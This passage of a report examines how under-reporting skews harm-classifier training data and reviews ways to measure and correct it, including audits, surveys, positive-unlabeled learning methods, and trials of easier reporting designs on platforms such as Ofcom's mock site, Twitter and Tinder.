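A classifier trained on reports can still rank messages correctly when report rates are unequal. Bekker and Davis prove that the order is always preserved if the report rate rises with the probability of harm. Suppose users report 20 percent of the harmful messages among those that are 90 percent likely to be harmful, and 10 percent among those that are 60 percent likely to be. The scores are 0.18 and 0.06, which exaggerates the ratio between the two groups but keeps them in the right order.

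That is a reasonable assumption for insults, since people probably report the most blatant ones most often. It fails for grooming, where an experienced moderator may be sure of the danger while the child still thinks of the offender as a friend.

The skew also matters less when unreported harms look like reported ones. If a scammer sends the same message to 10,000 people and 20 of them report it, the training data still includes the text that the other 9,980 received. The skew is more worrying for bullying by classmates, which may not resemble the bullying by strangers that children report more often.

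Other sources of labels can make up for missing reports too. When a classifier independently flags 90 percent of some harm, halving the report rate barely changes what reviewers see, as an earlier example showed. This assumes the classifier doesn't miss the same cases users fail to report.

A company can also train a separate classifier for each harm and give each its own threshold. The 20-fold gap between insults and grooming would then stop mattering, because their scores would no longer be compared. But report rates can differ just as much within a single harm. In the earlier example, the report rate was 20 percent for children groomed by strangers and 2 percent for those groomed by trusted adults. A classifier that can tell the two apart would score a stranger's messages ten times as high as equally dangerous ones from a trusted adult.

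## Can the skew be measured and corrected?

Reports alone can't show whether a harm is rare or just rarely reported, so a company needs other data to measure the skew, such as expert labels for messages that nobody reported. Once it has estimated what share of each kind of harm gets reported, it can give rarely reported harms more weight in training.

### Random-sample audits

Suppose experts audit a random sample from a million messages and estimate that 1 percent of the million, or 10,000, are harmful. If users reported 500 of those, the report rate is 5 percent. Repeating this calculation for each type of harm would show the skew directly.

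The main obstacle is the amount of labeling required. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) calculates how many random items people must label to estimate a harm's prevalence to within 20 percent of its true value, with 95 percent confidence. The number is about 9,500 if the harm makes up 1 percent of the content, and about 96,000 if it makes up 0.1 percent. For bullying on Facebook, at 0.08 percent of views, the same formula gives about 120,000. Even with that many labels, an estimated report rate of 5 percent could be anywhere from 4.2 to 6.3 percent.

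The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation. Wei and colleagues examined what that phrase means and recommend reporting both recall, the share of harmful content the system finds, and precision, the share of its removals that are correct. Plain accuracy can be very misleading. They tested a filter built from ten keywords on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9 percent of them toxic. The filter missed two-thirds of the toxic comments, yet it classified nearly 95 percent of all comments correctly because most were harmless.

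Measuring recall requires estimating how much harmful content is still online, and stratified sampling reduces the number of items people must label to do this. A classifier scores every item, and auditors sort the items into bins by score. They label a small random sample from each bin, then label more from the bins where their estimates are least certain. They then multiply each bin's rate of harm by its share of all items and add up the results. A poor classifier makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people assign the labels and the auditors sample every bin.

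Wei and colleagues tried this on comments from December 2022 in six Reddit communities, looking for personal attacks. They used eight bins, labelled 50 comments from each, and then calculated how many labels they would need for an estimate within 20 percent.

| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Labels needed, random sample | Labels needed, stratified sample | Saving | Highest possible recall |
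|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 26% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 33% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 42% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 30% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 33% | 83.6% |

The recall figures are upper limits because the researchers couldn't see most removed comments and counted every removal as a personal attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice also remove many off-topic comments, which probably explains much of that subreddit's high figure.

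The savings could be much smaller for harms that people seldom report. Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and the auditors put the 10,000 highest-scoring messages in one bin and the rest in another. If the classifier places 800 of the harmful messages in the top bin, dividing the labels optimally between the bins reduces the number needed from 96,000 to about 27,000. If it places only 100 there, the audit still needs about 91,000. A classifier trained on reports is likely to be closer to the second case for early grooming, so stratification would help least where the company has the fewest reports.

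Measured recall also depends on which content is sampled. Wei and colleagues point out that the Act would allow a platform to calculate recall either on all visible content or only on content that users had flagged. The second option takes less work but leaves out every unreported harm. Under either option, auditors can't count harms they don't recognise. For example, an expert who drew "nice blue door" at random would mark it harmless.

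### Surveys as an outside benchmark

Surveys can find some of those harms, because the person affected knows what the message meant. A platform could ask users what they had experienced, as Bogotá's crime survey does, and check its own records to see whether they reported it, instead of relying on their memories.

Suppose that 300 of 10,000 randomly chosen users say they received an unwanted sexual message in the past week, and the company's records show that 15 of them reported one. The reporting rate would be about 5 percent, although chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 7.5 percent. Checking the records would also avoid counting people who say they reported a message but didn't, a problem that probably affects surveys like Ofcom's.

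Survey results depend on what the survey asks. Instagram's BEEF survey mixed harassment with advertising and app crashes, so its overall total was a poor benchmark for harm reports. Surveys also count people rather than messages, and they miss anyone who has left the platform. A child who still considers a groomer a friend will answer "no" when asked about grooming, so the survey underestimates how common grooming is and overestimates how often it is reported. Survey answers also don't give a classifier any message text to learn from unless users agree to share the messages.

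### Repeat reports of the same event

When several people can see the same problem, their repeat reports help show how readily people report it. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) used repeat reports in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* to study complaints about fallen trees, broken pavements and similar problems in New York and Chicago. The cities didn't know when each problem began or how many went unreported.

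The first report proves that a problem exists. The researchers then counted further reports until the city inspected or fixed the problem, or until a set period ended. In the simplest version of the method, the reporting rate is the number of further reports divided by the total time watched. If 100 fallen trees are watched for ten days each and receive 50 further reports in total, the rate is 50 divided by 1,000, or 0.05 reports per tree per day. At that rate, people would take 20 days on average to first report a fallen tree. Under the same model, people would report 78 percent of trees that lay for 30 days and 39 percent of those that lay for ten.

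In New York, the researchers estimated that people took 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, the estimated delays were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. When the researchers adjusted for the type of problem, they found that some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. They also checked their estimates using storm damage, because they knew roughly when it had happened.

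A platform could adapt this to public posts by counting further reports per thousand views instead of per day. It would need to log duplicates and keep watching after the first report, which is difficult if it hides posts at that point. People would also have to report independently. A campaign like the one in Pakistan would greatly inflate a post's report rate, while readers who assume someone else has already reported the post would lower it.

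Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bedbugs in a flat. The same goes for a threat sent to one person.

### Comparing similar messages across groups

Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, offer a way to learn something without repeat reports. Their method assumes that there are no false reports, that the report rate is constant within each group, and that items with the same features are equally likely to be harmful in every group. The probability of a report is then

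P(s=1 | x, g) = P(y=1 | x) × c(g)

where g is the group and c(g) its report rate. If people report comments about one group half as often as otherwise identical comments about another, the method puts the difference down to reporting. It can then estimate how many times more common harm is in one group than in the other, even though it can't say how common harm is in either.

The researchers developed the method for underdiagnosed conditions and violence between partners, but also tried it on 400,000 comments from news sites. The method estimated the highest rates of toxic speech in comments that mentioned transgender, Black, Muslim or gay people, which agrees with earlier research.

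The third assumption is risky for private threats, because "See you after school" may be harmless from most senders but frightening from one classmate. In simulations where the same features indicated harm more often in the group with more harm overall, the method underestimated the gap between the groups. Such an estimate could still serve as a lower limit.

### Randomised prompts and buttons

A company can test its own reporting flow by showing an active prompt to a random half of its users. Both halves should encounter about the same mix of harm, so a large difference in upheld reports would come from the prompt.

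This gives the ratio between the two report rates, not the rates themselves. If users with the prompt send 50 valid reports about insults and the others send ten, the prompt multiplied the rate by five. But the rates could be 50 and 10 percent, or 0.5 and 0.1 percent. The ratio does show that the ordinary rate is at most 20 percent, because the rate with the prompt can't exceed 100 percent. Moving the report button for a random half of users would also give only a ratio. Ofcom's trial could measure the report rate itself only because its researchers had chosen the harmful videos and knew how many times people had seen them.

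The experiment would still show how friction affects reporting of different harms. If the prompt multiplied reports of insults by five but reports of grooming by only 1.2, the company would know that the prompt had increased the skew.

To estimate the report rate itself, the company could ask recipients of randomly chosen messages whether the message was harmful. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analyses a similar problem in online advertising, where people can respond only to what they have been shown. If 10 percent of items are shown and 1 percent are both shown and liked, people would like 10 percent of all items. This holds only if, among items with the same features, the chance of being shown doesn't depend on whether people would like the item. A question about harm meets that condition if it is asked at random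 times, but may not if it appears after a dislike.

Kato and colleagues also assume that everyone who sees an item responds, but real users dismiss prompts. Suppose a company asks the recipients of 10,000 randomly chosen messages whether the message was harmful. Fifty of the messages are harmful, and users normally report five of them. If every recipient answered truthfully, the company would get 50 "yes" answers and correctly calculate a report rate of 10 percent. But if 40 percent of all recipients answer and only 20 percent of those who were harmed do, because the others close the app, the company gets ten "yes" answers. It scales them up to 25 to account for the 40 percent response rate and calculates a report rate of 20 percent, twice the true figure.

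### Weighting reporters by past reliability

Weighting reports by each reporter's track record addresses false reports, while the methods so far mostly address harms that go unreported. A simple score is the share of a person's past reports that reviewers upheld, adjusted so that a single upheld report doesn't count for too much. For example, a company could start everyone with an imaginary record of three upheld reports out of ten. Someone with eight upheld reports out of ten would then score 11 out of 20, or 55 percent, and a newcomer with one out of one would score 4 out of 11, or 36 percent.

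Weighting reports by each reporter's past accuracy should make careless and malicious reports less influential, as Etienne and Çelebi hoped when they recommended it. But the accuracy scores depend on reviewers' decisions, including mistaken ones. After a moderator rejects the streamer's report about her blue door, her next report counts for less, even if it is about the same man. A coordinated group can also earn good scores by reporting obvious spam before it starts reporting its targets.

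Reliability weights could also make the skew worse. Frequent reporters build up long records, and at REspect! they were more politically uniform than other reporters. Someone who only ever reports one frightening message has no record. Using the weights to decide which reports reviewers read first would therefore be safer than using them to decide which reports enter the training set.

### Inverse weighting

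If a company can estimate its report rates, the usual correction is to weight each valid report by 1/e(x), where e(x) is the estimated report rate for that kind of content. For example, if users report 10 percent of insults and 0.5 percent of grooming messages, each reported insult counts as 10 insults and each reported grooming message counts as 200.

The unreported messages need correcting too, because the classifier would otherwise treat the other 199 grooming messages as harmless. Bekker and colleagues enter each reported message twice, once as harmful with a weight of 1/e(x), or 200, and once as harmless with a weight of 1 − 1/e(x), or −199. On average, the negative weight cancels out the unreported grooming messages that are counted as harmless. If the report rates are right and there are no false reports, the training errors match, on average, those the company would calculate if it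 knew every true label.

Weighting gives the right count only on average, and an estimate based on few reports can be far off. In the earlier example, users reported five of 1,000 grooming messages, and multiplying five by 200 gives the correct total. But if each message independently has a 0.5 percent chance of being reported, the number of reports has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 450 messages. About one time in eight, the company would receive two reports or fewer and estimate at most 400 grooming messages. The estimate for insults, based on 100 reports with a weight of ten, has a standard deviation of only about 95. The easier button in that example raised the report rate for grooming to 0.6 percent, which would reduce the standard deviation of the grooming estimate only to about 410.

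The classifier also has to learn what grooming looks like from those five conversations. If all five involve offers of modelling work, weighting them more heavily will only help it recognise grooming that uses such offers.

A platform 1,000 times as large would receive about 5,000 reports of grooming, and the standard deviation would fall to 1.4 percent of the total. But more data doesn't correct a wrong report rate. If the company believes the rate is 1 percent when it is really 0.5 percent, its estimate will be half the true number of grooming messages. Underestimating a low rate is especially damaging, because a mistake of only 0.25 percentage points, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, doubles the estimate.

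### When the report rate is unknown

Before estimating how report rates differ, a company might want to know whether they differ at all. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a test for this, and its opening example is reports of harmful profiles on social networks. The test trains a classifier on the reports, then adds the highest-scoring unreported items to the reported ones until the set reaches the expected number of harmful items. It then checks whether the reported items look like a random selection from that set.

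The company has to know the prevalence of harm beforehand, and the test relies on scores that are already skewed. In the insults and grooming example, the test would add 1,895 unreported messages to the 105 reports, for a total of 2,000 supposedly harmful messages. The added messages would all look like insults and none like grooming, and at least 995 of them would be harmless. Grooming would then make up five of the 105 reports but only five of the 2,000 messages. The test would correctly find that report rates differ, but the company might conclude that users report grooming too often.

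Bekker and colleagues estimate the report rates and train the classifier at the same time. Their method uses one model for the probability of harm, f(x), and another for the report rate, e(x):

1. Train the harm model as if every unreported message were harmless, and use it to make a first estimate of the report rates.
2. For each unreported message, calculate the probability that it is harmful anyway, which is f(x)(1 − e(x)) / (1 − f(x)e(x)).
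3. Retrain both models using those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose the harm model gives a message an 80 percent chance of being harmful, and no one reports it. If users report 10 percent of such harms, the lack of a report lowers the probability only to 78 percent. If they report 90 percent, the probability falls to 29 percent.

The method can separate the two models only if the report rate depends on fewer features than harm does. A platform might assume, for example, that reporting depends only on whether a message is private and which version of the form the user saw. The method beat the simpler ones in tests on eight datasets, but the researchers gave it the features that affected labelling, which real companies would have to guess.

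Its estimates of the labelling rates were usually good, with a mean squared error below 0.1 on every dataset except the mushroom one. But a mean squared error of 0.1 would mean a typical error of about 30 percentage points, and the researchers tested no rate below 20 percent. Treating every unlabelled example as negative sometimes worked better than methods that assume a constant labelling rate, so a correction based on the wrong assumption can be worse than none.

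### Newer corrections

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, warn that this method can underestimate the report rate. It can also put the rate near 100 percent for everything users reported and near zero for everything else. They add a penalty that discourages such extremes and scale the weights so that they sum to one. Because of the scaling, only the ratios between report rates affect the weights, so the error cancels out if every estimated rate is half its true value. The company still has to know the overall prevalence of harm.

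When the researchers added their correction to an established method that assumes a constant rate, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on handwritten digits, but only 0.9 on small photographs and 0.2 on data from an Alzheimer's study.

In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) attach a confidence score to each labelled example, such as the share of annotators who consider it positive, so they don't have to guess which features affect reporting. Dividing that score by the estimated probability that the example would be labelled gives the same weight as 1/e(x). The scores can be systematically too high or too low, as long as they rank the examples correctly.

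On the small photographs, this method reached an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.801 for treating unlabelled examples as negative. But a similar method that assumed a constant rate reached 0.862, so correcting for bias added almost nothing. The correction helped more on handwritten digits, where the AUC was 0.898 with it and 0.883 without it. In the main experiments, the confidence scores came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled examples. A platform with that many randomly chosen, labelled messages would already have carried out a sizeable audit.

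To keep training stable, Kumagai and colleagues also raised any labelling probability below 1 percent to 1 percent. This limit would erase the correction in the insults and grooming example. A message that looks like an insult has a 1 percent chance of being harmful and reported, so its weight stays at 10. One that looks like grooming has a 0.05 percent chance, and raising this to 1 percent cuts its weight from 200 to 10. A platform could choose a lower limit, but the weights would then vary more.

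The work closest to AI products is *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026). They trained models to use actions such as copying the text to predict whether people approve of a chatbot's answers. Users may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation, so a missing action means different things in different chats. Like Bekker and colleagues, they estimated both the user's opinion and the chance that the user acts on it.

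The researchers measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On a dataset of answers rated for safety, treating silence as disapproval scored 0.55, simple inverse weighting 0.59 and the new method 0.79. On a dataset about helpfulness, inverse weighting scored 0.06, worse than the 0.12 for no correction, while the new method scored 0.31. On a third dataset, the new method's advantage over no correction was about 0.65 when 10 percent of satisfied users acted and 0.10 when 90 percent did, suggesting that correction matters most when feedback is scarce. However, the researchers simulated the users' actions from existing ratings, and those actions signaled approval rather than reporting harm.

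Published results for positive-unlabeled learning methods may also be too optimistic. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many of them use known negative examples to choose the best version of a model. A company that has only reports and unreported messages doesn't have such examples.

### Harms that nobody reports

Weighting cannot correct for a harm that nobody reports, because the weight would be one divided by zero and there would be no report to apply it to. Kumagai and colleagues therefore assume, as earlier work on biased labels does, that practically every kind of positive example has some chance of being labelled. Labels for a harm that nobody reports have to come from audits, red-team testers, synthetic examples or people outside the platform.

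A company can't tell from its reports that it has reached this limit. If 1,000 messages contain a particular harm and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being reported, there is a 37 percent chance that the company receives no reports of that harm, just as it would if the harm didn't exist.

Report rates can also depend on things the platform doesn't record, such as whether the victim is afraid of the sender or goes to the same school. Teisseyre and colleagues say that reliable modelling is then impossible unless the missing information becomes available. This is a serious problem for harm reports, because a platform would have to be very intrusive to measure fear or shame.

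### Private messages and conversations

The harms that most need an audit are often the hardest to audit. To estimate how common a harm is when it appears in 0.1 percent of private messages, staff would have to read about 96,000 messages, of which only about 100 would contain it. Many users would reasonably object. If the messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company can't read them. Even to study public Reddit comments, Wei and colleagues had to justify their work under EU data protection law, and they relied on its provisions for scientific research.

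Software could rate messages without showing them to staff, much as the study of Claude conversations did. But Wei and colleagues warn that relying on classifiers alone biases the estimate. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If 0.1 percent of messages are harmful, it will flag about 1.1 percent of all messages, roughly 11 times the true figure. The company could subtract the false alarms, but only if it knew their rate very precisely, and measuring that rate requires people to read some messages.

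Users could volunteer their messages for an audit, but people with embarrassing messages would be less likely to volunteer, and the other person in the conversation wouldn't have agreed. For chatbots, an auditor might have to read months of someone's conversations to see a growing dependence or delusion. A survey or a randomly timed question intrudes less, because the user decides what to share, but it misses harm that the user doesn't recognise.

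## Which easier reporting designs still give usable signals?

Correcting skewed reports takes audits, surveys and assumptions that are hard to check, so it would help to collect reports that are less skewed. To improve training labels, an easier design should raise the report rate, keep false reports low enough for reviewers to handle, and narrow the gap between harms that people often report and those they rarely do. A design that raises the report rate can still widen the gap, as the easier button did in the example of insults and grooming. A company can check whether a design widens the gap by testing it on a random half of its users, even if it doesn't know how much harm goes unreported.

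### A button for suspicious emails

The most thorough test of an easy report button comes from office email. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening dangerous files. They worked with a large company that had added a report button to its email program. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent 14,733 employees eight imitation phishing emails each, at random times. Employees could report an email by clicking the button, and could also tick a box to say they had opened its link or attachment.

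The company knew how many imitations it had sent, so it could measure the report rate directly. Employees reported 11,035 of the 117,864 imitations, or 9 percent. Two-thirds of the employees saw a warning on the imitations, which may have raised the rate. About a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. The researchers found no sign of fatigue over the 15 months, although 90 percent of the people who used the button reported six emails or fewer.

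Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of employees' reports at 68 percent, or 79 percent if reports of spam count as correct. Those figures must include reports of the imitation phishing emails, because accuracy was much lower for other emails. Of the 7,191 reports about these other emails, 3,531 were about harmless emails and 2,371 were about spam or newsletters, so only 18 percent were about anything dangerous.

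The company could handle the reports because a second automated filter, slower and stricter than the first, checked every one. Staff decided only 689 cases, about one and a half a day. This is a good way to deal with false reports, but most of the verdicts came from software. A company that used those verdicts as training labels would mostly be training its new classifier to reproduce the filter's decisions.

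Even with an easy button, reporting varied by imitation and by how people used computers. Everyone received the same eight imitations, but they reported the most-reported one 2,538 times and the least-reported one 832 times. People who used computers all day reported 22 percent of the imitations they received, compared with 7.6 percent for people such as shop staff who mostly used one specialised program. Since nobody had a harder button, the study can't show whether the easy one narrowed these differences.

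Phishing is also a favourable case, unlike threats written for one person, because criminals send the same email to many people and a few reports can expose all the copies. In the last five months, employees' reports led the researchers to 252 large phishing campaigns containing 28,830 emails.

### Short tutorials

Another approach is to teach people to use the existing form. Ratajczak, Riddle and colleagues tested this for Ofcom in March 2023 with 2,862 UK adults, in *Boosts for online safety*. They reused the mock video platform from the earlier trial, made the flag visible to everyone, and again showed each person three neutral and three potentially harmful videos.

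One group had no tutorial. The others saw three annotated screens, watched a video, or practised using each button. All three tutorials covered liking, commenting and sharing as well as reporting, and none encouraged people to report. The times in the table come from Ofcom's *Boosting users’ safety online* (2023).

| Tutorial | Median time | Reported at least one harmful video | Reports of harmful videos | Reports of neutral videos | Harmful videos reported in the right category |
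|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% | 37 | 0 | 54% |
| Annotated screens | 19 seconds | 9% | 85 | 1 | 56% |
| Video | 1 minute 18 seconds | 16% | 178 | 6 | 56% |
| Practice | 3 minutes 18 seconds | 23% | 239 | 10 | 54% |

The practice tutorial raised the report rate for harmful videos from just under 2 percent to about 11 percent, doing about as well as the active prompt in Ofcom's earlier trial. But people who had practised were no better at choosing a category, so a company that relied on users' categories would get more mislabelled reports as well as more correct ones.

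Ofcom concluded that none of the tutorials increased reporting of neutral videos. In the technical report, Ratajczak and colleagues were rightly more cautious, writing that the counts were too low to support any conclusion about over-reporting. Even so, false reports made up only 4 percent of the total in the group with the most.

When the researchers asked everyone to report a seventh video, 40 percent of the participants who had practised reporting still didn't. When asked why, a quarter of this group said they didn't want to, and a fifth said they didn't know how.

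Participants couldn't skip the tutorials and used the platform immediately afterwards, so the trial doesn't show how many people would choose to sit through three minutes of instructions, or how long the effect would last. A tutorial also can't make a child less afraid of a classmate, so it would probably help most with harms that people don't report because they don't know how.

### One tap first, details later

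Meta has promised EU users a reporting tool within two clicks. A platform could go further by counting a single tap as a report and then inviting the user to add details, so that it would still have a report from someone who gave up at the category step.

The phishing button worked much like this, and it had a useful optional tick-box for employees to say they had opened the link or attachment. Among employees who fell for an imitation phishing email and then reported it, only 3.7 percent failed to tick the box. But employees ticked it wrongly in 13 percent of all reports about imitations, so optional details need checking too.

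No published trial appears to have compared a one-tap report with an ordinary form, but the tutorial trial allows a rough estimate of how many reports a form loses. Across the four groups, participants pressed the flag on harmful videos 716 times and completed 539 reports, so they abandoned about a quarter of them. In Ofcom's earlier trial, almost everyone who opened the form finished it, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

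Subtracting those presses from the total in Ofcom's paper leaves 79 presses on neutral videos, and only 17 of those became reports. Counting every press as a report would have increased valid reports by a third but more than quadrupled false ones. The form filtered out many presses that were probably accidental or made out of curiosity.

That filter would matter more on a real platform, where harmless videos far outnumber harmful ones. If 1 percent of videos were harmful and people behaved as they did in the trial, about 24 percent of completed reports would concern harmful videos, compared with only 8 percent of presses. A platform could record both, using presses as a weak signal to help reviewers decide what to look at and giving more weight to completed reports.

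### Asking what happened

Twitter, now X, tried to make the category step easier. On its old form, users had to choose which rule a tweet had broken. In late 2021, Twitter began testing a form on which users first said what had happened, then confirmed or rejected a rule that Twitter suggested. Twitter compared this to a doctor asking a patient where it hurts instead of asking for a diagnosis.

The company later gave the new form to everyone and said that "actionable reports" had risen by 50 percent during six months of testing, according to Engadget. This suggests that more useful reports came in, but it doesn't show what share of all reports was useful. If a platform went from 1,000 reports, 200 of them actionable, to 2,000 reports, 300 of them actionable, the number of actionable reports would rise by 50 percent while their share fell from 20 to 15 percent. The redesign also made it easier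 to report abuse of other people and added options for hate speech, so the new question may not explain the whole increase.

Asking people what happened should help most with harms they can describe but can't match to a rule, such as the comment about the streamer's blue door. Many of the extra reports would probably concern content that the rules allow. A manager at Twitter said the "vast majority" of what people reported already fell into a grey area that didn't meet the criteria for a violation. Twitter still wanted these reports because they might reveal problems that no rule covered yet. Engineers would need a separate label for content that hurt someone without breaking a rule, or these reports would end up as "not harmful" examples.

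In 2019, Twitter said it had removed 2.5 times more private information with an easier reporting process. This suggests that many of the additional reports were valid, but without the same figure for other harms, it doesn't show whether the gap narrowed.

### Guidelines and text boxes

Some designs add features to the form to try to improve the reports. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver asked 2,936 US adults to choose one of seven rule-breaking posts and flag it. They randomly assigned each person to one of 54 forms, which differed in their categories, guidelines, text box and information about who would review the report.

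People rated the forms on seven-point scales. Adding guidelines with examples raised the rating for how much of the review process people could see from 5.15 to 5.44. Adding a text box raised the rating for how fully people could express their objections from 4.94 to 5.67, but also made the form feel slightly more demanding (3.86 instead of 3.66). Neither addition changed how likely people said they were to flag posts in future.

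The experiment doesn't show how either addition affects the report rate or false reports, because the researchers told everyone to flag something and every post broke a rule. Another 496 people opted out during the survey. Comparing how many quit each version might have shown which forms discouraged people, but the analysis covers only those who stayed.

Guidelines that explain what a platform prohibits could plausibly reduce false reports. They could also widen the gap between the harm people experience and the harm they report, since someone who doesn't find their experience listed may decide that it isn't reportable.

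Ninety participants wanted to choose more than one category, which would be easy to allow. One of the seven posts was both racist and sexually explicit, and a form that accepts only one category would record only one of those problems. A classifier can learn from an example with several labels, so a company has little reason to make users pick one.

### Questions from an AI assistant

A text box leaves users to guess which facts a reviewer needs. In *FeedAIde*, Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej (2026) built a tool that asks for those facts. When a user starts a report, the tool sends a screenshot and a log of recent actions to a language model, which suggests up to three things the user might want to report. The user picks one or writes their own, then answers two follow-up questions. The model then writes a summary.

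The researchers tested the tool on bug reports and feature requests, not harm reports. They used a gym's staff app with about 20 active users, who had submitted only two reports through its text box in more than a year. Seven employees each reported two faults and requested two features, once with the text box and once with the new tool. On a four-point scale for ease, they gave the new tool an average of 3.71 and the text box 2.86.

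Two experts then rated 54 of the reports on a scale from 0 to 2. For explaining how to reproduce a fault, the text-box reports scored 0.14 and the new ones scored 2. Much of that improvement came from the automatic log, which users didn't have to write. One expert was also one of the researchers, but the two experts agreed closely.

A similar tool might have asked the streamer whether "nice blue door" referred to anything in her life, and her answer would have given the moderator the missing fact. But the original tool's first suggestions matched what users wanted to say only about 30 percent of the time. Although a gym employee can easily reject a wrong guess about an app fault, a frightened person might accept the nearest suggestion, and the label would then reflect the model's guess. Keeping the user's own words alongside the summary would let a reviewer notice when this happens.

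Privacy is also a bigger problem for harm reports. The tool automatically captures the screen, which could show an intimate picture or a private conversation. The researchers also told the model that users don't know they are talking to a language model. People describing abuse should know whether a person or a model is reading their answers.

### Prompts triggered by a classifier

In all the designs so far, the user has to start the report. The dating app Tinder instead scans private messages for harmful language and asks the recipient of a flagged message, "Does this bother you?" If they say yes, the app takes them through the reporting process, according to Quartz's *Tinder is using AI to monitor DMs and tame the creeps*.

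Tinder (2021) said that reports of inappropriate messages increased by 46 percent among members who had seen the prompt. This is a company figure, and it isn't clear what Tinder compared. If it compared these members with members who hadn't seen the prompt, part of the difference would come from the messages they received, because the prompt appears only after the software has found something suspicious.

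More seriously, the prompt collects labels only where a model has already detected possible harm. Tinder has a related feature that warns people before they send an offensive message. According to Axios' *Tinder tries to curb offensive messages* (2021), Tinder trained that feature's detector on language users had previously reported. If the prompt relies on a similar detector, it will help people most with reporting the kinds of messages they already report.

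Suppose that users report 10 percent of insults and 0.5 percent of grooming messages, and that a prompt triples the report rate for messages the classifier recognises as harmful. If the classifier recognises 60 percent of the insults but only 2 percent of the grooming messages, the report rate rises to 22 percent for insults and 0.52 percent for grooming. Insults go from being 20 times as likely to be reported as grooming messages to 42 times as likely.

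A company could reduce this problem by asking the same question about a small random sample of messages that the classifier considers safe. Each "yes" would point to a harm the classifier had missed.

The prompt still has two advantages over a button. It reaches the only person who can report a private message, and it records "no" as well as "yes". On a dating app, the same sexual remark may be welcome in one conversation and threatening in another, but an ordinary report button doesn't record when the recipient welcomed it. Both answers could help a classifier avoid false alarms about messages it already flags, but they wouldn't help it find the ones it misses.

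### Blocking and reporting together

People often block someone without reporting them, so Instagram now lets users do both in one action. Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) announced this option for private messages but gave no figures for its effect. Meta did report that teenagers who had seen a safety notice made a million blocks and a million reports in June 2025, but those figures relate to the notices, which encourage people to block and report, not to the combined button.

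The combined option has a good chance of narrowing the gap, because it adds a report to the blocking that people who receive unwanted messages already do. In Thorn's 2025 survey, at least 22 percent of children who had experienced an online sexual interaction blocked the other person without reporting them. If half of that 22 percent had used a combined button, the share who reported would have risen from 53 to 64 percent.

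There are also reasons to keep a separate block button. People block former partners and annoying acquaintances who have done nothing harmful, and if every block also sent a report, those reports would be false. Someone who fears retaliation may want to block quietly, and might not block if it always sent a report. A report sent automatically with a block may also identify an account without showing which message was harmful, so a reviewer would have to search the conversation before labelling anything.

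### Blocks, mutes and dislikes as weak labels

A company could also learn from actions that people take without reporting anything. These actions would give it weak labels, which are easy to collect in large numbers but often wrong.

Dislikes are plentiful. In the tutorial trial, people who had no tutorial disliked 15 percent of the harmful videos they saw and reported fewer than 2 percent. But the total number of dislikes implies that they also disliked about 4 percent of the neutral videos. At those rates, if 1 percent of 10,000 videos were harmful, the harmful videos would receive 15 dislikes and the neutral ones 396. Fewer than 4 percent of the dislikes would be on harmful videos, so a dislike has the same weakness as a chatbot's thumbs-down.

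Dislikes also depend on how familiar people are with the buttons. People who watched the video tutorial disliked 34 percent of the harmful videos, more than twice the share disliked by people who saw the same videos without a tutorial. A classifier trained on dislikes would partly learn which users press buttons.

A block is a stronger signal because it ends contact with someone, but it applies to the account rather than to a particular message. A single block is weak evidence, while independent blocks from several people are much stronger. Suppose that 1 percent of the adults who message teenagers are dangerous, and that a teenager blocks 40 percent of the dangerous adults and 5 percent of the others. An adult blocked by one teenager then has about a 7 percent chance of being dangerous. If an adult messages three teenagers and all three independently block them, the chance is 84 percent.

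This works well for strangers who contact many teenagers. A trusted adult who grooms one child will get one block at most, and probably none while the child still considers them a friend. Blocks would therefore miss many of the same cases as reports. Organised groups could also coordinate to block a target, as the network in Pakistan did with reports.

Meta already uses blocks as a weak signal. It treats adults whom teenagers have blocked as potentially suspicious. It said it would avoid recommending accounts that mainly feature children to these adults, and would hide their comments on those accounts. Applying these limits to an innocent adult by mistake harms them much less than a suspension would. Meta's announcement doesn't mention using blocks to train a classifier.

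Mutes are probably the weakest of these signals, since people also mute accounts that are merely boring. A platform could make mutes and blocks more informative by asking an optional question afterwards, such as whether the other person had done something harmful. The mute or block would still take effect if the user ignored the question.

### How the designs compare

No study of these designs measured whether the reporting gap between harms narrowed. The table marks anything not directly tested as "unmeasured" and shows which figures come from companies.

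| Design | Raises the report rate? | Keeps false reports low? | Narrows the gap between harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
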